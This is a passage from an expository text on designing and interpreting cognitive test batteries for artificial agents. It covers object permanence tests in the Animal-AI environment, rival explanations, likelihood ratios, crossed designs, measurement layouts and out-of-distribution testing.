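Going to where an object vanished and searching there is arguably a good part of object permanence, but Voudouris and colleagues classify it as a rival because an agent can do it without understanding that the ball still exists. Choosing a blackout test therefore partly defines "object permanence" here, by requiring an agent to infer a location where it never saw the object. Someone with a weaker definition could accept the cup tests alone, but would have to make a weaker claim.

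### How much a pass is worth

How much a pass favours the capability over a particular rival depends on the *likelihood ratio*:

*P*(pass | capability) / *P*(pass | rival)

In the earlier notation this is (1 − *s*)/*g*. The evaluator updates a belief by multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio. A confidence of 50% means odds of 1 to 1.

When both kinds of agent pass 90% of the time, as in the earlier invented example, the ratio is 1, and even a thousand passes leave the odds unchanged. If agents with the capability pass 80% of the time and the others pass 10% of the time, the ratio is 8, and three independent passes multiply the odds by 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. A sceptic who began at 100 to 1 against the capability would now put it at about 5 to 1 in favour. Each failure would multiply the odds by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

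The controls and baseline agents help replace invented figures with measured ones. If an agent passes 80% of the controls, a reasonable guess is that it would pass 80% of the tests if it had object permanence, or perhaps slightly fewer because of the demands on memory. The heuristic agent's pass rate on the tests estimates the denominator for one rival. That rate ranged from about 4% on the grid tests and 11% on the cup tests to nearly half on the chick tests, so a pass on a grid test is much stronger evidence against this rival than a pass on a chick test.

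Against other rivals the order changes. Suppose that an agent with object permanence passes 80% of all tests. The policy of going to where the reward was last seen passes 80% of cup tests and 10% of blackout tests. The policy of going behind the largest wall passes 70% of blackout tests and, since it must pick a cup at random, a third as many cup tests as an agent with object permanence. Three passes in each family then give these multipliers:

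| Passes | Against "where last seen" | Against "largest wall" |
|---|---|---|
| Three cup tests | 1 | 27 |
| Three blackout tests | 512 | about 1.5 |
| All six | 512 | about 40 |

Neither family is much use alone, but together they make both rivals unlikely. The evidence for the capability is only as strong as the smaller of the two multipliers, which the evaluator can raise by adding tests on which going behind the largest wall fails. A pass with 12 holes and no walls would multiply the odds against that policy by another 12, if an agent following it picks a hole at random and steers as well as an agent with object permanence.

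Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the passes are independent, meaning that, for a given policy, passing one test does not make passing the next more likely. Three runs of the same arena rarely meet this condition. Suppose the 10% in the denominator comes from the one agent in ten whose habit happens to fit that arena, rather than from luck on each trial. Such an agent passes all three runs, so the chance of three passes under the rival is still 10%, not 0.1%, and the multiplier is at most 8 instead of 512.

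### A confound found after publication

The dispute over infants' preference for a helpful puppet shows that even researchers who take controls seriously can overlook a rival explanation. In the scenes from Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), a Climber with its eyes fixed uphill failed twice to climb a slope before a Helper pushed it up or a Hinderer pushed it down. Infants of 6 and 10 months mostly reached for the Helper.

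A control tested whether infants simply liked upward movement by replacing the Climber with an eyeless block that never moved by itself. Infants then chose equally between the puppet that pushed the block up and the one that pushed it down. But in the original scenes the Climber also bounced for several seconds when it reached the top, which the block did not do. The control therefore removed the bounce along with the Climber's apparent goal, so the infants' indifference is as consistent with a liking for bouncing as with a liking for helpers.

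Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, varied the bounce for three groups of sixteen 10-month-olds:

| When the Climber bounced | Prediction if infants like helpers | Prediction if infants like bouncing | Infants who chose the Helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| After being helped | Helper | Helper | 12 of 16 |
| After being hindered | Helper | Hinderer | 4 of 16 |
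| After both | Helper | No preference | 8 of 16 |

Only the second and third conditions could distinguish between the explanations, and both results supported the bouncing explanation. In another experiment, with no bouncing, 7 of 8 infants preferred a neutral puppet to the Helper. Scarf and colleagues suggest that infants disliked seeing the Helper collide with the Climber. The groups were small, however. The result of 12 out of 16 is significant at the 5% level in the study's one-tailed test, but would not be in a two-tailed test.

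Hamlin (2015) replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* that the new scenes had their own confound, because they obscured the Climber's goal. The Climber's pupils were loose and often pointed downhill. It moved up and down at the same fast speed, without seeming to struggle or fall, and kept climbing between the Helper's pushes.

Hamlin showed 24 infants the 2007 videos and another 24 the 2012 videos. In both sets, the Climber bounced after being helped. If bouncing were enough, both groups should have preferred the Helper. After the 2007 videos 20 of 24 infants chose it, but after the 2012 videos only 9 of 24 did. Since the two sets of videos differed in several ways, Hamlin also filmed new scenes that differed only in gaze and in how the Climber moved at the end. When the Climber looked uphill and did not bounce, 19 of 25 infants chose the Helper, compared with 12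 of 25 when its eyes were loose and it bounced.

These results count strongly against bouncing as the whole explanation. But Hamlin did not repeat the condition that had most strongly supported that explanation, in which the Climber bounced only after being pushed down. Neither paper includes the most telling test, which would have been this condition with a Climber that clearly looks uphill, because infants who like helpers and infants who like bouncing would then reach for different puppets.

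The 37-laboratory replication, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2024), then cast doubt on the preference both sides had been trying to explain. Mitchell calls it a strong negative result for the original hypothesis, though it may not settle the question. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* cites several failed replications but reports a preference for helpers in 11-month-olds. It measured where infants looked, which may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, and used a scene with a ball instead of a hill.

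Evaluators of artificial agents can avoid part of this trouble. Scarf and colleagues needed new infants for each condition and lost 15 from their main experiment, mostly because the infants did not finish. An evaluator who has saved a copy of an agent can test it on a new control as soon as a critic proposes one, and can repeat the original test many times to confirm that there is a result to explain.

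### Rivals that nobody has listed

A battery can rule out only the rivals that its designers or their critics have thought of, and combining two known rivals can create a new one. For example, an agent might go to where it last saw the reward, unless the lights have gone out, in which case it goes behind the largest wall. It would pass the cup tests, the grid tests and many of the blackout tests. With the invented figures above, the six passes multiplied the odds by 512 and by 40 against the separate policies, but would multiply them by only about 1.5 against the combination. The agent would fail blackout tests in which the ball rolls behind the smaller of two walls.

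The plausibility of this combination depends partly on whether the agent's training included blackouts. The combination is a more complicated rule than either of its parts, and training rewards a special rule for blackouts only if blackouts occur. If none did, it is hard to see how an agent would have learned it.

Suppose an evaluator starts out 45% confident that the agent has object permanence and 45% confident that it follows one of the listed rivals. The remaining 10% goes to an unlisted policy that would pass every test in the battery as often as object permanence would. Enough passes will eliminate the listed rivals, but the ratio between object permanence and the unlisted policy will stay at 45 to 10. Confidence in object permanence therefore levels off at about 82%, however many tests of the same kinds the agent passes. Only a new kind of test can raise it further. The 10% is a guess,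 and the right figure can't be calculated.

The experience of Burden and colleagues suggests that evaluators should consider more than a few rival explanations for an agent's results. They split into two teams. One simulated agents with known strengths and weaknesses, and the other tried to diagnose those agents from their results. The second team knew the test battery well but left wall colour out of its analysis. One simulated agent failed 90% of the time when a wall was bright green, and the team attributed its failures to a slight weakness with lava.

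Evaluators may also miss explanations that would make no sense for a person. Voudouris and colleagues (2025) give the example of image-recognition networks whose accuracy can collapse when a picture is changed in ways people cannot see. These networks had been relying on superficial features such as textures. Researchers initially overlooked this possibility, partly because the networks' successes seemed so human.

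The mere possibility of another rival does not defeat every claim. Hamlin describes critics of infant research who reject all rich interpretations because a simpler explanation is always possible. That objection applies equally to every experiment, so it cannot be used to separate good experiments from bad ones. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposed fairer rules in 1998, which Scarf and colleagues set out to follow. One is that researchers should not presume a hypothesis false until it is proven. Another is that people who explain an infant's performance by sensory or motor processes must provide evidence for those processes. By the same rules, a critic of a claim about an agent should name the rival policy and a task on which it would fail. The critic who suspects the combined policy can do both, and the evaluator can then run the agent with the ball behind the smaller wall.

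## Why the set of tasks must be large and systematically varied

One run with the ball behind the smaller wall would not show whether the agent follows the combined policy, because either kind of agent could pass or fail by accident. Repeating the run averages out such accidents, but every repeat has the same distance, wall colour and direction of roll, and the agent may be responding to any of them. A battery therefore needs many tasks to measure pass rates precisely, and it must also vary those tasks to show what the rates depend on, since even thousands of tasks can be too alike to show this.

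### Luck and precision

In the three-cup task, an agent that picks an area at random passes one time in three. Its chance of passing at least three of four trials is

4 × (1/3)³ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁴ = 9/81 ≈ 11%

An evaluator who gives four trials each to twenty guessing agents should expect about two of them to look competent by passing at least 3. Twelve trials each would fix this, because a guesser has only a 0.4% chance of passing at least 9 of 12, the same 75% threshold.

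Measuring how good an agent is takes far more trials. If an agent passes 3 of 4 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its underlying pass rate runs from about 19% to 99%, so the result is compatible with either usually failing or almost never failing. If it passes 300 of 400, the interval is 75% plus or minus about 4 percentage points. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it requires four times as many.

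Evaluators need this precision mainly for comparisons. Suppose an agent passes 75% of the tests with a hidden reward and 85% of the controls with a visible one. With 40 tasks of each kind, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the true difference may be zero. With 400 of each kind, the margin is between 5 and 6 points, and the evaluator can be fairly confident that hiding the reward affects performance.

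### Crossed designs

Even a precise pass rate can leave it ambiguous why an agent fails. Suppose the simulated agent whose trouble with bright green walls looked like a weakness with lava were tested on a battery in which such walls appear only in arenas with lava. Its failures would fit both explanations equally well, and ten thousand more arenas of the same two kinds would not help to decide between them.

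In a *crossed design*, every value of one feature appears with every value of the others. Crossing lava with wall colour gives four kinds of arena: green walls with lava, green walls without lava, grey walls with lava and grey walls without lava. With 25 arenas of each kind, the evaluator can compare 50 green arenas with 50 grey ones, and lava is equally common in both groups. The evaluator can also use the same 100 arenas to compare 50 with lava and 50 without. Because every task contributes to both comparisons, a crossed design needs fewer tasks than a separate experiment for each feature. It can also reveal an *interaction* between features, as when an agent fails only if green walls and lava occur together.

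The tasks in O-PIAAGETS, the object permanence battery, vary in at least a dozen ways, including the size and distance of the reward, how long it stays hidden, the number of possible hiding places and the presence of ramps. Even if twelve features had only two values each, there would be 4,096 combinations. This is the main reason a serious battery has thousands of tasks, though a few hundred would measure an overall pass rate well enough.

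An evaluator can economise by using a balanced fraction of the combinations. Take three features: the side to which the ball rolls, the wall's colour and the distance. They have eight combinations, but four are enough to pair each value of one feature once with each value of another:

| Side | Wall | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Green | Near |
| Left | Grey | Far |
| Right | Green | Far |
| Right | Grey | Near |

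If an agent passes only the near tasks in this table, we can't tell whether the cause is distance, which is the obvious explanation, or a strange rule that links side and colour. This is because the near tasks are also the ones that pair left with green or right with grey. Using only a fraction of the combinations therefore means assuming that such rules are rare. That assumption is riskier than it sounds for trained systems, because they sometimes learn rules that no person would think of.

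Another option is to have a program draw every feature independently at random for each task. The features then have no systematic connection, but in small sets they will still correlate by chance. These chance correlations shrink as the set grows, from a typical size of about 0.23 between two features in a set of 20 tasks to about 0.02 in a set of 2,000.

Some task features cannot be varied independently of others. An arena with no walls has no wall colour, and the grid task needs a ramp from which the agent can look down at the holes. If an agent does badly on grid tests, the evaluator needs other tasks with ramps to find out whether ramps are the cause.

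### Why near-copies add little

Programs can also produce thousands of arenas that differ only in trivial ways, for example in moving the ball by a few centimetres. Results on such near-copies are hardly more independent than repeated runs of one arena. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They calculate an *effective sample size*, the number of unrelated observations that would give the same precision:

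effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of tasks, *m* is the number in each family of near-copies, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. Each task counts in full when *ρ* is 0, but when *ρ* is 1 the agent either passes or fails all the tasks in a family, so each family counts as a single task.

The 2024 comparison of trained agents with children used 1,512 cup tests. Suppose, for illustration, that these came in 126 families of 12 and that *ρ* was 0.5. The tests would then count as about 233 independent tests, and the margin of error around a pass rate of 75% would be 5.6 percentage points instead of 2.2. Doubling the size of every family to 24 would raise the effective number only to 242, and it could never exceed 252 however many tests were added to the same families. Doubling the number of families instead would raise it to 465.

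The right value of *ρ* depends on the agent as well as the tasks. Results from an agent that picks moves at random will hardly correlate within a family, while an agent with a habit tied to one layout may pass all 12 versions or none. Evaluators should therefore estimate *ρ* separately for each agent by checking how often results within a family agree.

Near-copies are more useful when they differ only in the feature under study, as a test and its matched control do. Comparing their results then cancels out whatever makes both arenas hard. If each result has variance *σ*² and the two results have correlation *ρ*, their difference has variance 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*). A positive correlation therefore makes the comparison more precise, although it makes an average less precise. With a correlation of 0.5, an evaluator needs half as many matched pairs as unmatched pairs for the same precision.

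### From passes and failures to a profile

Testing an agent on a varied battery produces a long list of passes and failures, each with a description of the task. Burden and colleagues interpret such lists with a *measurement layout*, a set of equations for how a task's demands and an agent's abilities combine to affect the probability of a pass.

A *demand* is a measurable feature that makes a task harder, such as the distance to the reward. The layout expresses the matching ability in the same unit. A *linking function* then converts the difference between the two into a probability:

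*P*(meets the demand) = *σ*(ability − demand), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*)

Here *σ* is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, and is unrelated to the variance above. When ability equals demand, the probability is 50%. An agent with a navigation ability of 20 metres reaches rewards at 20 metres half the time, rewards at 10 metres nearly always, and rewards at 30 metres hardly ever.

Most tasks make several demands at once. If a task requires the agent to see the reward and to get to it, the layout multiplies the two probabilities:

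*P*(pass) = *σ*(navigation − distance) × *σ*(vision − smallness)

Multiplication reflects an assumption that one ability cannot make up for the lack of another. For example, good vision does not help an agent that is stuck on a ramp.

Consider two invented agents. The clumsy one has a navigation ability of 10 metres and a vision score of 8. The short-sighted one has a navigation ability of 18 metres and a vision score of 4. A near reward is 8 metres away and a far one 12 metres away, while a large reward has a smallness of 2 and a small one a smallness of 6. For a far, large reward, the clumsy agent's chance of passing is *σ*(−2) × *σ*(6), or about 0.12 × 1.00 = 12%. The same calculation gives the other entries:

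| Reward | Clumsy agent passes | Short-sighted agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| Near and large | 88% | 88% |
| Near and small | 78% | 12% |
| Far and large | 12% | 88% |
| Far and small | 11% | 12% |

An evaluator who used only easy tasks (near and large) and hard ones (far and small) could not tell these agents apart with any realistic number of trials. The other two kinds of task are much more informative. If an agent passes a near, small task and fails a far, large one, the evidence favours the clumsy profile by about 47 to 1. A failure on a far, small task favours it by only 1.02 to 1.

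The actual calculation compares a continuous range of possible profiles instead of two. It starts with wide ranges for the abilities, updates them with all the agent's results using Bayes' rule, and approximates the answer by random sampling because an exact solution is too hard to compute. The resulting profile has an estimate and a standard deviation for each ability.

Burden and colleagues add terms for behaviour unrelated to ability. They include side preference in the linking function, so that a right-leaning agent is predicted to do better when the reward is on the right and worse when it is on the left. A noise term allows for results that the demands do not explain. Some demands also interact. In their navigation layout, a reward behind the agent is treated as 1.5 times as far away.

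Psychologists who measure human abilities usually work out how hard a question is from how many people get it wrong, which requires many test-takers. A measurement layout instead derives difficulty from the features of the task, so an evaluator can use it to test a single agent. But the evaluator has to know which features make the task hard. If an agent finds corners difficult and long straight runs easy, a navigation ability measured in metres will describe it poorly, however many arenas it has attempted.

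### What 69 tasks revealed about competition entries

Burden and colleagues first tried the method on 68 entries to the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition held in the same simulated environment. They chose 69 simple tasks in which an agent had to see a reward and go to it, and inferred each entry's navigation and vision abilities.

Two weak entries, Thursday and MadStorks, had similar pass rates of 30% and 28%. Thursday's estimated navigation ability was almost twice that of MadStorks (0.71 against 0.39, on a scale that ends at 5.3), and the analysis attributed its low score to a strong tendency to go right, even when the reward was on the left. A pass rate cannot provide this kind of diagnosis. But the standard deviations of the two navigation estimates were 0.50 and 0.33, so the difference in ability may not be real.

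The estimates of side preference were even less certain. Their standard deviation was set to 1 at the start of the analysis, and for most entries it was still above 0.7 after all 69 tasks. The ability estimates for entries in the middle of the ranking were also uncertain. Juohmaru, which passed 54% of the tasks and failed mostly the harder ones, had an estimated navigation ability of 2.50 with a standard deviation of 1.08.

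More tasks would help, especially tasks close to the limit of an agent's ability. With a logistic linking function, the information that one result provides about an ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a pass. A task that an agent passes half the time is therefore about 13 times as informative as one it passes 98% of the time. Since agents have different limits, a battery for many agents has to cover a wide range of difficulty, and a large part of it will be too easy or too hard to provide much information about any one agent.

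Even these rough profiles had some predictive value. Burden and colleagues held back a fifth of the tasks, predicted each entry's chance of passing them, and measured the errors with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. For entries that passed between 20% and 70% of tasks, the profiles gave better predictions than the entry's average pass rate. Outside that range, there was little variation left to explain.

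### Thirty simulated agents and a blind diagnosis

Nobody knows the true abilities of the competition entries, so their profiles could be wrong without anyone noticing. The two-team test avoids this problem by using simulated agents. Team A set the probability that each of 30 agents would pass each kind of task, then generated results at random from these probabilities instead of running programs in an arena. Team B designed the measurement layout and diagnosed the agents without seeing the probabilities.

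The results covered 2,188 task instances. The tests that required object permanence were 359 cup tasks, 191 grid tasks and 36 chick tasks. Team B's layout had seven abilities: object permanence, memory, vision, navigation on flat ground, and handling ramps, platforms and lava. It also had terms for side preference and noise.

Team B described the agents correctly in about 75% of cases. It recognised all five reference agents, including one that always passed, one that passed half the time and one that wandered at random. It also did well with agents that had object permanence and one weakness. One such agent passed 95% of tasks without lava but 10% of tasks with it. Team B identified the weakness, and its predictions for unseen tasks had a Brier score of 0.067, against 0.250 for predictions based on the agent's average performance.

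How close the estimates came depended heavily on whether the layout included the right features. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in object permanence was 0.28 across all 30 agents. It was 0.13 for the 13 agents that Team A had built using only features in the layout. (For vision the error was larger in this smaller group, 0.24 against 0.16, so including the right features did not improve every estimate.)

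Team B made its worst mistakes on two agents that Team A called "fraudsters", concluding that both had object permanence. The agents followed the rival policy of going to where they had last seen the reward. This policy fails only on some of the chick tasks, and the two agents passed 99% and 94% of all tasks.

The chick tasks were too few to influence the overall fit much. Even if a fraudster failed all 36, those failures would make up less than 2% of its results. The layout also had no feature marking tasks in which the reward ended up somewhere other than where the agent last saw it. The analysis could therefore only treat these failures as noise or as a small weakness of some other kind, and Team B did report a slight preference for the left in one of the fraudsters.

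Burden and colleagues suggest giving the chick tasks more weight when an agent does well on everything else. Inspecting the chick tasks separately might have been enough here, because an agent that passes 99% of other tasks would almost never fail ten chick tasks in a row by chance.

The uneven numbers also limit how precisely anyone can compare the families. Suppose an agent's true pass rate is 75% on both cup and chick tasks. With 359 cup tasks and 36 chick tasks, the difference between its observed pass rates has a margin of error of about 14.8 points. Adding another 359 cup tasks would reduce this only to 14.5 points, while adding 359 chick tasks would reduce it to about 6, provided they were sufficiently different from each other.

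Testing Agent 23 exposed a different imbalance. Team A had designed it to pass navigation tasks and cup tasks but do badly on the other object permanence tests. The layout included platforms as a feature but not task type, and the cup tasks happened to be the only object permanence tests without platforms. Team B therefore concluded that the agent had weak object permanence and trouble with platforms. Burden and colleagues call this a reasonable reading of the results, which seems right, since an agent that had trouble with platforms would have produced much the same pattern.

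A battery with ten times as many cup tasks would have led to the same diagnosis, with more confidence. To separate the explanations, evaluators would need cup tasks with platforms, or grid and chick tasks without them. Adding tasks to an unbalanced battery makes the estimates more precise but does not remove its confounds, so a wrong explanation can look well established.

Other errors came from the structure of the layout. In it, object permanence depended on memory, so when an agent had object permanence but forgot quickly, Team B lowered its estimates of both object permanence and memory. Team B also gave a lower object permanence score to an agent that became confused when there were many hiding places, because additional places were included in the layout as a demand on object permanence. The second result is an error only if object permanence is defined to exclude keeping track of several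 possible locations.

The test conditions were fairly favorable. Both teams knew the battery, and the simulated agents passed or failed each task independently with simple probabilities, which a trained agent is unlikely to do. The 75% success rate is encouraging for the method, but it probably overstates how well evaluators would do with real agents of similar complexity. In the 2024 comparison by Voudouris and colleagues, trained agents had mixed results, and only the children's pattern across tests and controls gave robust evidence of object permanence.

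### Putting a number on construct validity

With balanced tasks and a good layout, evaluators can explain an agent's results on one battery. Whether the battery measures object permanence in general is a further question, about construct validity. Statistical models can make part of this question precise.

The oldest approach is *factor analysis*, which psychologists developed in the early twentieth century to study intelligence. It starts from correlations between tests. Suppose many agents take cup, grid and chick tests, and their pass rates correlate at 0.72 for cup and grid, 0.63 for cup and chick, and 0.56 for grid and chick. If one common ability explains all three correlations, each is the product of the two tests' *loadings*, where a test's loading is its correlation with the ability. Loadings of 0.9 for cup, 0.8 for grid and 0.7 for chick fit these figures exactly. The square of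 the cup loading is 0.81, so 81% of the variation in cup scores reflects the common ability.

The model fits the three correlations exactly because it has three loadings to adjust, so the fit is not evidence for the model. With a fourth test, it would have to fit six correlations with four loadings, and it could fail. A more serious problem is that the calculation does not show which ability the common factor represents. All three tests also require steering, so the factor might reflect only steering ability.

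Control tasks can help to settle this. Suppose that scores on controls with a visible reward correlate at 0.85 with both the cup and the grid scores. The correlation between cup and grid scores that remains among agents with equal control scores is

(0.72 − 0.85 × 0.85) / (1 − 0.85²) ≈ −0.01

No correlation remains. In this invented case, agents that do well on cup tests also do well on grid tests only because they steer well, and the high loadings are evidence of a shared demand for steering. If a substantial correlation had remained, the evaluator would have better reason to think that the tests share something else, though it could still be memory.

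These calculations also need many agents. With 20 agents, a correlation of 0.72 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.41 to 0.88. Twenty versions of one program provide less information than twenty unrelated agents, for the same reason that near-copies of a task provide less than distinct tasks. A factor that distinguishes today's agents from one another may not describe how any single agent works. If every agent tested had perfect object permanence, the ability would cause no variation in their scores, and factor analysis would not detect it.

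A measurement layout avoids the need for a population, but its scales can be hard to interpret. Burden and colleagues express object permanence in seconds multiplied by positions, with a maximum of 48.4. This unit assumes that doubling the time a reward stays hidden adds as much difficulty as doubling the number of hiding places. They acknowledge that object permanence is hard to put on a scale, since cognitive scientists usually discuss it as present or absent. The score also has no obvious counterpart in a test where objects disappear into boxes, or in a test of a different ability.

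A common scale for different tasks would make such comparisons possible. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), including Burden, argue in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that general scales allow evaluators to both explain and predict results. If a scale predicted an agent's results on tasks that look different but make the same demands, that would be good evidence of its construct validity. Evaluators could test this by comparing the Brier score of predictions from the scale with that of predictions from the agent's average result.

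But a layout can predict an agent's results accurately while explaining them wrongly. Team B misread Agent 23, yet the team's layout predicted the agent's results on held-out tasks almost perfectly, with a Brier score of 0.012 against 0.250 for the average. The held-out tasks came from the same battery, so platforms still coincided with the object permanence tests that the agent tended to fail. On a cup task with a platform, the layout would probably have predicted a failure, while an agent built to Team A's specification would have passed.

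## Testing outside the training distribution

An explanation or an agent's policy can work for every task in a battery and still fail on a task outside it. Control tasks do not guard against this if the agent has trained on tasks like those in the battery. Suppose its training included thousands of three-cup tests and their controls. It could learn a separate response for each situation: take the left ramp if a ball drops out of sight on the left, the middle ramp if it drops in the middle, the right ramp if it drops on the right, and head straight for any ball that stays in view. This agent would do about as well on the tests as on the controls and would easily beat the heuristic agent. It would also handle every wall colour and distance covered in training. In the earlier notation, training on the battery raises *g*, the chance of passing without the capability, towards 1 on all the tasks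 at once.

The agent may instead have learned one general rule that covers all four situations, but its results would look the same either way. The same problem arose with the chimpanzees that learned 17 rules for particular combinations of pictures. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes two precautions that animal researchers take. They test the same skill in several setups that call for different movements, and they often record only an animal's first experience of a new setup. If an agent has already practised for millions of steps, evaluators cannot tell what would be new to it unless they know what it practised.

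### Stating what the agent trained on

"Out of distribution" has no meaning until someone states what the training distribution was and which feature of the test lies outside it. Otherwise, any new arena could count as outside the distribution because some pixel differs, or inside it because the simulator's physics are the same. If every training ball rolled left, a test with a ball that rolls right is out of distribution. But if the ball rolled right in 1% of 100,000 training arenas, the agent has seen this about 1,000 times, and the test only checks a rare case.

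An experiment in *The Animal-AI Environment* used the same four kinds of maze to test two agents with different training. Both learned with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One practised on randomised 2 × 2 mazes. The other practised in arenas with more and more randomly placed walls, and never met anything like a maze. Their success rates were:

| Training | 2 × 2 maze | 3 × 3 maze | Scrambled maze | Circular maze |
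|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 mazes | 99% | 78% | 55% | 41% |
| Random walls | 64% | 70% | 53% | 39% |

The 2 × 2 maze is an ordinary held-out test for the maze-trained agent but an out-of-distribution test for the agent trained on random walls, so the latter's 64% is arguably better evidence of general navigation skill than the former's 99%. The 3 × 3 maze does not seem to be inherently harder, since the agent trained on random walls did slightly better there. The maze-trained agent's 21-point drop therefore probably comes from unfamiliarity. It still scored higher than the other agent on every maze, so a larger drop does not make an agent worse. The table gives results for one selected agent of each kind, and gaps of two points mean little.

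*The Animal-AI Environment* asks anyone who uses its published tests to disclose how they trained their agents. This is hard to do for a language model trained on most public text, but an agent's training arenas are files that researchers can publish.

### New levels from the same generator

Reinforcement learning researchers have often used "generalisation" to mean success on new levels generated by the same program as the training levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) measured how this success depends on the number of training levels. They used their benchmark Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with computer-generated levels. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, then compared the agents' scores on those levels with their scores on new ones.

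Agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones in almost every game. The gap shrank as the training sets grew, but closing it took as many as 10,000 levels. The number of levels needed depends on how varied they are. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that 1,000 levels are enough in MiniGrid, whose tasks are less varied, while Procgen needs more than 10,000.

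In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on levels in a fixed order. An agent started each game at the first level and moved on whenever it completed one, as in many arcade games. Agents became competent at the first several levels of most games and seemed to be making progress. When the experimenters put the levels in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing they could use on other levels.

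Closing the gap between training and test scores does not show how an agent would perform on levels that the generator never produces. In CoinRun, one of the 16 games, the generator always places the coin at the right-hand end of the level, so the scores do not show what the agent would do if the coin were elsewhere.

### Kinds of shift

A *shift* is a stated difference between the training distribution and the test. The examples below are for an agent trained on tasks with hidden rewards.

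| Shift | Example | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| New values | Training has 4 or 8 holes, the test has 12 | The agent's rule extends beyond the values it has met |
| New combinations | In training, balls roll left past green walls and right past grey ones; in the test, a ball rolls right past a green wall | The agent does not treat each combination as a separate case |
| New appearance | The walls are purple for the first time | Success does not depend on the colours used in training |
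| Simplified task | The test leaves out the lava that surrounded the hiding places in training | Success does not depend on the missing element |
| New task type | Training has only cup tasks, the test is a grid task | Success does not depend on one kind of apparatus |

Testing an agent on new values is less demanding when they lie between the values used in training. An agent trained on 4 and 8 holes might manage 6 by blending two responses it already has, but 12 would require it to extrapolate.

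Evaluators should choose a shift that would expose the shortcut they suspect. This matters more than how far the test is from the training distribution. An agent that always goes to where it last saw the reward could pass all five of these tests, however unfamiliar the arenas, but it would fail if the lights went out briefly while the ball was rolling.

The further a test lies from training, the more possible reasons there are for an agent's failure. If an agent fails when the walls are changed to purple, it may have relied on the old colours to find the reward, or it may not recognise a purple wall as an obstacle. An agent trained only on cup tasks may fail a grid task because it has never had to drop into a hole.

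### Comparing the drops

Evaluators can find out how much of a failure comes from such side effects by applying the same shift to the control tasks, for example by using purple walls in both the tests and the controls. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar precaution in Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball against rows of bricks. The experimenters compared the effect of recolouring the bricks with that of recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changed a similar number of pixels. An agent that plays badly only when the bricks are recoloured depends on their colour. If it plays equally badly when the score display and wall are recoloured, almost any change to the picture may disrupt its play.

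Suppose an agent's pass rate on tests with a hidden reward falls from 90% to 40% after a shift. What this means depends on the controls. Here are two invented outcomes:

| | Before the shift | After the shift | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| Controls, outcome A | 95% | 50% | 45 points |
| Controls, outcome B | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

In outcome A, the agent also fails half the tasks in which it can see the reward. Most of the drop must therefore come from problems with perception or navigation, and only 5 points are specific to hidden rewards. In outcome B, the agent can still see and reach the reward in the new arenas, so 45 of the drop's 50 points are specific to hidden rewards. Its earlier success with hidden rewards evidently depended on something in the training arenas.

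Subtraction assumes that if hiding the reward made no difference, the shift would lower the test and control pass rates by the same number of points. It may be more realistic to multiply, on the assumption that an agent must meet the controls' demands before it can pass a test. Before the shift, the test pass rate was 90/95, or about 95%, of the control pass rate. At the same ratio, the agent would have passed 47% of the tests in outcome A and 85% in outcome B. It actually passed 40%, which is 7 points short in A and 45 in B, so the conclusion is much the same.

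Detecting a small difference between two drops takes many tasks, because the difference is calculated from four pass rates, each of which is uncertain. If each pass rate is measured on 400 independent tasks, the 5-point difference in outcome A has a margin of error of about 8 points and may be due to chance. The 45-point difference in outcome B is much larger than its margin of about 7 points.

The comparison also fails if the shift causes a floor effect on the controls. If the shift kept the ball hidden for longer, the 45 points could reflect forgetting.

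### Training on the controls, testing on the rest

Researchers who train their own agents can create the distribution shift themselves by training an agent only on control tasks, in which the ball stays in view, and then testing it on versions in which the ball disappears. The 2024 comparison with children includes agents trained on control tasks.

This design has two advantages. The agent has already practised with the ramps, lava and walls, so evaluators can check that it handles them before the test and discount clumsiness as an explanation for failure. Since no training ball ever rolled or fell out of sight, the agent also cannot have learned a special response for each hiding place, like the one in the cup example.

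If all the walls in the training arenas are transparent, the test introduces opaque walls as well as hidden balls, and the agent may fail because an opaque wall is new to it. The designers should therefore add opaque walls to the training arenas that never hide the ball. For the same reason, some training arenas should go dark for a moment while the ball stays where it is. The tests then differ from training only in that the ball moves out of sight.

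Even in the controls, where balls never move out of sight, the agent loses sight of a ball whenever it turns away, and it earns a reward if it turns back. Training on controls therefore gives it some practice with unseen objects, so evaluators should claim only that it had no practice with objects that moved out of sight.

An agent can also pass without any special response and still lack object permanence. It might have learned to keep heading for a ball for a second or two after losing sight of it, which helps when the agent turns on a ramp. That habit would let it pass some cup tests, so the battery still needs blackout tests.

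Critics can reasonably object that this design is too strict. Children have watched many things disappear and reappear before any psychologist tests them, while the agent has had no reward for learning about such events. If the agent fails, evaluators learn something about an agent with this training but very little about what the same algorithm could learn from richer training.

The value of a pass therefore depends on two separate choices, whether the test has matched controls and whether it lies outside the training distribution:

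| | Test resembles training | Test differs from training in a stated way |
|---|---|---|
| **No matched controls** | A pass supports the claim that the agent does well in situations like those of its training | A pass supports the claim that its success survives this change, whatever the success is due to |
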